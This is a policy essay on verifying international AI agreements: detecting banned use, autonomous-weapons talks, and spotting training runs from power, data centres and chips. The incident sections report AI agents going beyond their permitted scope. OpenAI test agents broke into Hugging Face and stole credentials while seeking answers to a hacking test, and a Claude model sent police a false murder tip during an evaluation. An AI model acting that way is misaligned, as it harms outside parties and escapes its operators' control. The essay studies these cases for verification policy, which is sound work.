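In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents were looking for answers to help them pass a test of hacking skill. One of the models used was a prototype that OpenAI says was for internal use only.

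A ban on using AI for computer attacks might not clearly cover this case, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A ban on development would cover it only if the prototype exceeded the agreement's limit. Negotiators could close the gap by making developers responsible for any harm a test causes outside the test environment, whatever the model's purpose.

The break-in also gave outsiders evidence of a model that OpenAI had not released. An accident at Sverdlovsk had similarly drawn attention to weapons work that satellites could not identify. But a verifier can't rely on accidents, and a careful developer would have fewer of them.

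### Which uses can outsiders notice?

Public release is the easiest use to detect. A rival government can open an account and test whether the model does something the agreement forbids. Selling a banned model is also hard to mistake for an innocent activity. However, the developer may have used the model privately for months before releasing it. If the developer has published the parameters for anyone to download, the violation is obvious but irreversible.

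When a company or ministry uses AI internally, there is no product to examine and there may be no victim outside the organisation. Staff work in the same offices and use the same data centres whether the model is permitted or banned. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a limit on AI's role in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order a launch. An adversary probably could not observe whether the other side was keeping to such a limit, at least until it was too late to matter.

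Private use leaves records. A company may store its models' inputs and outputs, which is more than a verifier could usually expect from a weapons laboratory. But the company controls those records, so an outsider needs either its cooperation or an inspector inside, and what an inspector could establish is a separate question. Without either, the verifier depends on employees coming forward, as happened with Biopreparat.

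### Did a person or a program choose the target?

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A strike by one is as visible as any other strike, but the feature a ban would forbid is a decision made inside a computer. As Scharre and Lamberth put it, a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one. An investigator who recovers a drone's wreckage might find a camera and a powerful chip, which would show that the drone could have chosen its own target but not that it did.

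Even a drone's behaviour may not show whether it chose its own target. If it keeps following a moving lorry after jamming has cut its radio link, it is probably steering itself, but a person may have picked the lorry before the link failed.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating something outsiders can see instead. Governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not a person controls them. They could also agree on how uncrewed ships must behave near other vessels, and let each navy decide how to program that behaviour. The drone ban would be easier to check, but it would take away a cheap weapon that many armies now depend on. The shipping rule would work only for behaviour that others can observe, and a navy could change that behaviour overnight with new software.

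The UN talks have not reached the question of how to check a ban, because governments still disagree about whether to have one. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as lasers designed to blind people. Its 128 members decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented them from opening negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026.

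The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover the technology. Most participating governments thought those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

The members settled for having a group of government experts draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants rules that keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, said it regretted the outcome.

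The Convention has no formal verification system. Scharre and Lamberth list it, along with the Geneva Protocol, among several agreements that rely on states to observe one another. This can work for blinding lasers, because a soldier blinded by one is evidence of its use. With autonomous weapons, however, a victim's wounds don't show whether a machine or a soldier selected the target.

A state that can't tell whether its enemy has handed targeting to software can't respond in kind. It may also wrongly conclude that the enemy has done so and drop its own restrictions.

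### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

People had clearly died, but it was unclear what part AI had played. The American armed forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target. But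 it does suggest that a person's approval of a strike might be weak evidence of human control.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A military customer doesn't need to tell its supplier how it uses a model, and it has good reasons for secrecy. A foreign government has little chance of finding out if even the head of the company that made the model doesn't know.

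The Pentagon investigated, but its findings were still secret in late November, nearly nine months after the strike. The administration was still silent on 1 July, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), by the Atlanta radio station 95.5 WSB. Two weeks later, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that it blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

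No agreement on AI targeting was in force, so the Pentagon had no violation of one to hide. A government that had broken such an agreement would have had a stronger reason to keep its investigation secret. The public learned as much as it did because American officials talked to journalists, and officials in a closed country are less likely to do that.

### How Hugging Face found an intruder

At Minab, the victims could see the harm but not the software. When software is the weapon, even the harm may need finding. The break-in at Hugging Face shows a well-equipped victim doing this quickly:

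- 9 July: OpenAI's agents began the attack, which lasted until 13 July.
- The week of 13 July: Hugging Face noticed it. The company uses AI to sort through security alerts, and a combination of alerts pointed to an intruder.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in and said that it had told the police. OpenAI got in touch to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI.
- 19 July: OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked its own systems.
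- 20 July: OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen access credentials. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them.
- 21 July: OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

Forlini gives the dates of the attack and of OpenAI's announcement. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the exchanges between the companies from a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI realised its own agents were the intruders only when Hugging Face told it about the credentials.

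Hugging Face detected the attack in less than a week, but by then the agents had spent a weekend inside its systems. Its records of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions showed that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considered whether the agent ran on a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or on a freely downloadable model without any. It did not consider that the agent might be a leading company's unreleased prototype, running in a test that had gone wrong.

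It took eleven days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to confirm that OpenAI was responsible, which is very fast compared with the investigations in Syria. It was that fast because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and then admitted responsibility. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still have been looking for a criminal.

### How long a false murder tip went unnoticed

The second case was far less serious but took much longer. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was having a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them.

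The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, covers this and similar cases, some of which involved American government websites. It rates their effect on the world as minimal.

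The police had little chance of recognizing the tip as a false one from a machine, because people also send in tips that lead nowhere and the two look much the same. The tip was one form among many, whereas Hugging Face's intruder had left thousands of unusual actions behind.

Expertise doesn't always help a victim notice an incident. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations affected by the first three of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents had noticed them before Anthropic told them, although one was a security company. The fourth happened in January 2026, and Anthropic itself did not find it until August.

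Anthropic's search for these incidents shows what a developer can do with its own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (stored records of what a model did) from cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

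Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million. No outside observer could find violations that rare by watching a company's buildings or internet traffic. Anthropic could find them because it had the full text and a model to analyze it, though a model from the same family as the one under investigation may not be ideal for this task.

These cases are public largely because the companies responsible disclosed them. A deliberate violation would probably take longer to come to light, because a government secretly using a banned model would be unlikely to search its own records for violations and notify the victims.

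### Where training is easier to see than use

The weapons pattern, in which use is easier to detect than development, holds best for AI when someone releases a banned model or uses one to cause damage the victim can notice. Even then, the victim may know it was attacked but not which model was used. Private use can be harder to detect than development, mainly because running a model takes much less computing than training it.

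Consider the model with 100 billion parameters again. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would keep ten thousand H100s busy for about thirty days. Suppose a ministry then uses the finished model to assess possible military targets, and each assessment involves 10,000 tokens:

one assessment = 10,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

The training run takes five billion times as much computation as one assessment. To run a thousand assessments a day, the ministry would need one server with eight H100s, which would finish the day's work in less than an hour and a half even at 5% of the chips' top speed. No satellite could pick out that server, and the ministry would have plenty of innocent reasons to own it.

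With nuclear weapons, by contrast, development is harder to detect than use, since a small centrifuge plant is much harder to detect from a distance than an explosion. A large training run also comes before the model is ready to use, so if outsiders can detect the run, it might give a verifier early warning, as a battleship under construction once did.

A large stock of chips would be a less distinctive signature than a battleship, because serving millions of customers also takes many chips. Dean and Larsen compare two versions of their made-up company. In the first, work on capabilities uses 66% of the computing. In the second, the company has agreed to slow down, so capabilities work uses 20% and serving customers uses 51%. Both versions could have the same buildings and chips, and much the same electricity bill.

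## How much electricity and hardware does a large training run need?

Two short formulas convert the size of a training run into a number of chips and an amount of electricity. The first gives the number of chips a developer needs to finish in a given time:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds)

The second gives the power they draw:

power = chips × watts per chip, including servers and cooling

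Suppose again that an H100 achieves 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, this time for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, these chips draw about 42 megawatts. The table gives results for runs of other sizes. Its last column is based on an assumed average draw of 1.2 kilowatts per American household, a figure from Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026).

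| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Same power in American homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.42 MW | 350 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.2 MW | 3,500 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 42 MW | 35,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 420 MW | 350,000 |

Even the smallest of these runs draws about 14 times as much power as a modern centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. But some weapons programmes have used more power. The substation that secretly supplied Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya had a capacity of about 150 megawatts, enough to power a training run of about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

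Proposals for an AI agreement set the limit at very different points in this range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists other proposals that put the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. The choice matters a great deal to a verifier because it changes how much hardware a banned run needs. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips for a 10²⁴ run would have cost about $10 million and those for a 10²⁷ run about $10 billion.

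### Why estimates of power per chip differ

Published figures for the power an H100 needs vary by more than a factor of two, mostly because they count different equipment.

| What the figure includes | Kilowatts per H100 |
|---|---|
| The chip alone, at its rated maximum | 0.7 |
| Its share of an eight-chip server, highest draw measured in training | 1.05 |
| Its share of the server, at the rated maximum | 1.28 |
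| Its share of a small site, with ordinary air conditioning | 1.6 |
| Its share of a data centre's full capacity | 1.75 |

A server also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans, so it needs much more power than its AI chips do. The manufacturer rates an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured one while it trained language and image models. Its draw peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts, even with the chips almost fully occupied. That is about 1.05 kilowatts per chip without cooling, close to Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.0 kilowatt.

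A figure of 1.3 kilowatts can be either the server's rated maximum without cooling or its actual draw plus cooling at an efficient site. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, assumes that cooling and other building systems add 20% at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere. Adding 20% to an actual draw of 1.05 kilowatts gives 1.26 kilowatts. Separate storage and network equipment would raise the total somewhat.

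The highest figure in the table, 1.75 kilowatts per chip, is the capacity a site must be able to supply, which Epoch AI estimates by multiplying a chip's rated power by 2.5. Large AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, or 1.05 to 1.4 kilowatts per chip. So 1.3 kilowatts is a reasonable average for a large site, while Parshall's 1.6 suits a small one with less efficient cooling.

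Estimates of past training runs' electricity use are often cruder. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) notes that many multiply the rated maximum power by the training time, because measurements are rarely available months later. The result is too low if it uses the chip's rating and leaves out the rest of the server, and too high if it uses the server's rating.

### Longer runs and newer chips

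A developer that can wait longer needs far fewer chips. At the same speed per chip, a 10²⁶ run needs about 96,000 H100s and 125 megawatts to finish in 30 days, but only 16,000 chips and 21 megawatts to finish in 180 days. Over two years, it needs about 4,000 chips and five megawatts. The total energy is about 90 million kilowatt-hours in each case, because the amount of computation is the same.

There is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing. A developer who waits can buy better chips and use better training methods, and at some point the later run overtakes the earlier one. Parshall uses a simple formula for the longest run worth starting:

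longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth rate of computing per dollar + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency + growth rate of spending)

Under an agreement that slowed AI research, Parshall assumes yearly growth of 6% in computing per dollar, 50% in algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computation) and 3% in spending. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to 0.49, so the longest training run worth doing would last about two years (1/0.49). At today's rates of improvement in chips and algorithms, the limit is less than nine months. A ban that slowed research would therefore make it more attractive to violate the ban with a long, low-power training run.

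For a 10²⁷ FLOP training run spread over two years, Parshall estimates 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. The formula at the start gives about 40,000 chips because its assumptions are less favorable to the developer.

The table of training runs also assumes 16-bit numbers. An H100 can perform almost twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. With them, a 10²⁶ run would need 16,000 H100s and 21 megawatts if the chips still reached 40% of their top speed.

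Newer chips reduce the power further. Parshall calculates that one of Nvidia's recent liquid-cooled servers needs about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly half the figure for an H100 server. With such servers and 8-bit numbers, a 10²⁶ run would draw about 11 megawatts, a quarter of the amount in the table.

Less efficient chips increase the electricity a training run needs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese-designed chips. It needs an estimated 170 megawatts, excluding cooling, for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, needs 0.85 kilowatts each. The same training run would therefore use about two and a half times as much electricity at Horinger as at Colossus 2.

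So far, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown faster than chips have become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI finds that this computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year. Runs have also lengthened by 26–50% a year, which reduces the power needed for a given amount of computation. Together, these trends imply that power should grow about 2.3-fold a year (4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.4), close to the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI observed.

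### The largest runs and data centres today

The largest training run of known size produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers seldom publish such figures, so some later runs may have been larger. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a figure of around 10²⁶ FLOP for recent training of leading models.

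Grok 4 provides a check on the formulas. Its developer trained it on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the formulas, training would take 145 days with 16-bit numbers or about 72 with 8-bit ones, and the hardware would draw 130 megawatts at 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The training time and power draw are both plausible, since Epoch AI reports that many training runs now last more than 100 days and that the largest draw more than 100 megawatts.

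The largest data centres have far more power than that. The next table shows Epoch AI's latest estimates for four of them. The power figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add 20–50%.

| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
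| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The power capacities in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are estimates, mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to the ranking, about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking's projection for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin is 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

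For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. IFP, an American think tank, compares a 100-megawatt data centre to an electric arc furnace melting 150 tons of steel. Parshall counts about fifty American industrial sites that average 150 megawatts or more, including metal smelters, steel mills, refineries and chemical works. About half of them generate their own power. A 10²⁷ run on H100s would rank among the largest of these sites by power demand, while a 10²⁴ run would use no more power than a few hundred homes.

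### What a large data centre consists of

Companies mount the servers in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. A newer Nvidia rack draws 190–230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

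The racks need a fast internal network because in conventional training all the chips work on one version of the model. After each batch of data, they exchange results and update it together. Slow links would leave expensive chips idle, so developers prefer to put all the chips in the same building. The chips don't need much room. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square metres. At that density, the chips for a 10²⁶ run would fit on a football pitch.

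Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment can take up a lot of space outside. In a modern AI data centre, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit. Air-cooled chillers then blow the heat away with large fans, or cooling towers get rid of it by evaporating water. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the equipment changes with the size of the site:

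- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site usually has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers.
- At 1,000, it can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels.
- At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

A 10²⁴ run on H100s would therefore need three or four containers.

A large site also needs a substation to lower high-voltage electricity to a usable voltage, along with heavy transformers and switchgear. Most large sites have rows of diesel generators in case the supply fails. The plans for one of Amazon's sites for Anthropic include 238 generators.

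Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than constructing its buildings. Quartz (2026) reports that buyers wait an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer, and that new transmission lines take five to ten years. Some companies avoid this wait by generating their own electricity. According to Ostrovsky, xAI installed gas turbines and had a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days.

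Most large sites take longer. The Abilene site was planned to take about two years to build. It covers about 3.5 square kilometres and had around 3,000 workers in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) uses satellite images to track construction at another site. Builders began clearing land in November 2021. The first building opened in April 2024, the second in November 2024 and the third, by Epoch AI's estimate, in June 2026. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, provided the cooling and power equipment is in place.

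The Omaha site also shows that a building's size may reveal little about the computing inside. Epoch AI assigns 79 megawatts each to the first and third buildings, but the first holds an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third about 111,000, because Google's newer chips do more with the same electricity.

### The same site can train models or serve customers

Everything in this description applies both to data centres that train models and to those that serve customers, since both need chips, cooling, a substation and backup power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* finds that training and inference need comparable amounts of power, although their demand varies differently over time. A verifier might be able to use that difference when inspecting known sites.

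xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI still owns it, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user. An observer outside the building would have little reason to notice the change, and would not learn whether Anthropic was training a model there or running one for customers. For Omaha, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

Inference doesn't always happen on such huge sites. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) points out that the current physical footprint of inference looks unlike a training campus, and predicts that some inference will move closer to users. An enormous single site is therefore evidence of training, but only weak evidence, because companies can run inference there too and use their computing for many other things.

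OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company used about half of its computing that year to serve customers and the other half for research and development. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs accounted for less than 25% of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. A company developing a new model from scratch would need several times the computation in the first table, though one that copied known methods could skip many of the experiments.

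One site can also carry out many training runs. Lee (2025) calculates that the largest data centre of late 2025 could have repeated the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*). On the assumptions used above, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in 13 days using all its chips.

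A site's size sets an upper limit on the training that could have happened there. A data centre with 3,000 H100s would need about 26 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% of top speed, so a verifier could rule out a run of that size unless other sites had shared the work.

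## Could a large training site be hidden?

A verifier can calculate an upper limit on how much training a site could have done only if it knows the site exists. Under an agreement, each government would declare its data centres, and the others would want to know whether it had left any out. They could look for hidden sites using satellite images, permits, electricity records, chip sales and informants, though all of these also produce false positives. On present evidence, a government would find it difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place but fairly easy to hide 1,000.

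### What satellite images show

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish most modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators beside it and a substation nearby. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that a substation next to a large building may serve something else, and that a large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. In China and the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be inside a plain building.

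Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three because analysts can estimate power from it:

power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling capacity depends on the type of cooling unit and on the number and size of its fans. The overhead allows for heat from sources other than computers. When Epoch AI could compare this method's estimates with another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The method fails if analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

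Thermal images record heat instead of light. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can pick out warm objects about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects images this sharp to show heat from roofs, chillers and substations. Thermal images can show whether a finished building is running, which ordinary photographs rarely do, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drones to take them for this reason. Heat doesn't identify a building as a data centre, because many factories are warm too.

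The Federation of American Scientists judges that ordinary satellite images are poor for finding a site nobody has heard of, but much better for following construction at a known one. Epoch AI usually starts its searches from an announcement, a news story or someone else's database. After the *New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched one county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

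A government could search far more thoroughly than a research institute. The cheapest commercial images cost about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $140 million. Most governments that worried about a secret AI project could afford that. Deciding which of the millions of buildings to investigate would be harder.

The best time to look is during construction. Builders take many months to clear land, lay foundations and put up a steel frame, and an image taken before the roof goes on may show how the racks will be arranged. The Federation of American Scientists used a series of images to check a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion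 in August. The announcement was months early, unless Khazna meant something other than the frame by "steel structures".

Photographs from aircraft show more detail than satellite images and can show a building from the side, but the observed state can refuse to let the aircraft in. In Memphis, where nobody could refuse the flight, aerial photographs exposed a violation of local rules. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, and photographs taken in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. Comparing the photographs with the permits worked because the turbines were outdoors and the permits were public.

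### Permits and electricity records

Permits can reveal a site before there is much to photograph. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application may give the address, the owner, the number of buildings and the capacity of each generator. But local governments differ in what they publish, and developers change their plans. Developers also have innocent reasons for secrecy. Cleanview, which sells a tracker of planned data centres, reports in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that developers often operate through opaque holding companies for as long as possible. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. A verifier who treated every shell company with a large building plan as suspicious would flag much of the American industry. A government with something to hide could also choose not to publish the permit.

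Electricity records are harder to obtain but would cover existing buildings as well as new ones. A data centre draws a large, fairly steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten list other customers with steady loads, including cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match. American officials have identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average mine's 75 megawatts would power nearly 58,000 H100s with their servers and cooling.

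Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining electricity records with images because the two are independent, so a building that looks ordinary may still show unusual electricity use. This would help detect a training site disguised as a warehouse. It would help less in telling a training site from a cryptocurrency mine, which also has a steady load and a lot of cooling equipment, so both methods could lead to the same mistake.

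The verifier would need the electricity company's cooperation, or a source inside it, to see the records. A site that generated its own power would not appear in them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that American policies encouraging data centres to supply their own electricity may make such sites look normal.

### How detection changes with the size of the site

Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size at which each method stops working. The table summarises their findings, using their figure of one kilowatt per chip.

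| H100-equivalents | Power | What it resembles from outside | If nobody tries to hide it | If somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Other very large data centres and heavy industry | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, factories | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | May escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Much harder to distinguish | Harder still |
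| 100 | 0.1 MW | Millions of ordinary business premises | Not feasible by physical signs | Not feasible by physical signs |

The change at around 10 megawatts occurs because large cooling towers are worth buying only above about five to ten megawatts. A row of them looks out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In an American survey, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Smaller sites use cooling equipment that is far more common. Buildings with central chillers contain 19% of the country's commercial floor space, and 43% of commercial buildings have packaged air conditioners.

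Three per cent is still a great many buildings in a country with millions of them, so an analyst could not just look for towers. Many towers are small rooftop units, whereas a data centre's are tall and stand in rows on the ground, which narrows the search. A more serious difficulty is that some large data centres don't have the signature. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects such designs to become less practical as racks draw more power, but for now a site well above 10 megawatts can lack the most useful sign even if nobody has tried to hide it.

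The 10-megawatt figure comes from a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer. He built an image classifier, a program that sorts satellite pictures by whether they show a data centre. It found every site above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis. They consider it enough to show that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but not that smaller sites are undetectable, since intelligence agencies may have better methods.

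Four small sites are a very small sample. A program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The program's perfect score on the large sites also doesn't measure how often it would raise false alarms, which overwhelmed the search for secret laboratories. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large industrial buildings, somebody would have to check a thousand buildings.

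A serious international effort might be able to inspect every large data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate missed some Chinese sites and companies have built many more since. Still, inspectors who visited 200 sites a year, roughly as many as chemical weapons inspectors do, could cover 1,325 in under seven years. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and visiting them all would take the same inspectors 50 to 150 years.

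### How much has already been found?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI gave the 15% figure in November 2025 as a share of AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%.

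Most of the missing 54% is presumably not hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and says that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. But the 46% estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so public researchers can't say how much computing remains to be located, let alone whether someone has hidden 1% of it. A verifier with declarations from governments would start with far more information.

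### Following the chips instead

A verifier could instead trace where each chip went. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this over searching for secret buildings, although they would do both. They doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centres. They also expect separate sites to become better at training a model together, so that no single building would have to be conspicuous. Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, and very few companies can make them.

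Several stages of chip production depend on only a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. In one respect, chips are easier to control than germs. If governments recorded every new chip from the factory to a declared site, a hidden stock could not grow, and it would shrink as chips failed.

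Inspectors could count chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay where their owners declared them. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so existing chips would probably need better protection before anyone relied on this method.

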